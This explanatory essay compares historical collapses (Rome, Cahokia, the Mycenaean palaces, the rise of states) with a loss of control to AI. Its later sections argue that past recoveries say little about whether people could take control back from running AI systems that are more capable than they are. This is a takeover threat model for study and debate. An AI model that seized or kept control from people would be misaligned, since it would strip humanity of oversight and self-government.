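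Returning to farming after a collapse would be much harder now than it was in the past. About nine in ten people in the Roman Empire were rural farmers, so if everyone else had taken up farming, there would have been one newcomer for every nine farmers. By 2050 about two-thirds of the world's people may live in cities, which would mean two newcomers for every person already in the countryside. Modern farms also rely on fossil fuels. Kemp estimates that the average European uses around 230,000 calories of energy a day in all forms, compared with about 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer.

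Farms, power stations and hospitals worked without today's AI in 2020, so losing it now would not by itself force people back to subsistence farming. Society could fall back on methods that are only a few years old, but this will become harder as the people who know those methods retire and organisations scrap the older systems.

Modern societies have other advantages. As far as Kemp can tell, nobody in the Han, Roman or Bronze Age states foresaw their collapse, and most people probably didn't know they were living through one. Governments now track harvests, disease and output, and engineers can often trace a failure to the minute. Records are far better, and more than 80 percent of people can read. But monitoring works only if somebody measures the right things, and financial regulators have had trouble finding out which AI services are critical.

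Scheffer told Resource that modern technology and international economic cooperation may stabilise societies, and that past results are no guarantee for the future. But he also said, in a statement from the University of Exeter, that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the mechanisms that destabilised older ones.

The modern world's own record is too short to rule out a substantial risk of global collapse. Even 200 years of industrial society without one would not be enough, because a society with a 1.5 percent chance of collapse each year has about a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, and a society with a 50 percent chance of collapse each year has a 1 in 16 chance of lasting that long.

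### Why past recoveries are weak evidence about permanent loss of control

Complex societies have always arisen again somewhere after a collapse, but these recoveries, however numerous, are little evidence of whether people could take back control from AI. The survivors of past collapses had to rebuild something that was missing. Once the Mycenaean palaces were gone, for example, none remained to stop Greek villagers from organising themselves differently. People who had lost control to AI would have to take it back from systems that were still running and might be more capable than they were, and no past recovery involved such a contest.

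Historical recovery also rarely means that the same society came back. Cahokia, on the Mississippi, was the first true city in what is now the United States, with 10,000 to 15,000 people at its height. Kemp writes that it later lost half its population within fifty years. Just over a century after that, people had abandoned the city and a region stretching for hundreds of kilometres, and nobody rebuilt it. Cities returned to North America because other people built them elsewhere. If all of humanity lost control, there would be no outsiders to start again.

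Kemp's history also contains a discouraging parallel, because humanity as a whole never regained its independence from states. People lived without states for most of the past 300,000 years. The first state appeared in Egypt in about 3100 BC, and states now cover nearly all habitable land. Individual states often fell, but Wismayer reports that new hierarchies always emerged, stronger and with more sophisticated bureaucracies. Many people later won votes and rights within states, partly because rulers died, quarrelled, and needed soldiers and taxpayers. AI systems might have none of those weaknesses, though they would still need chips and electricity, which people might be able to cut off.
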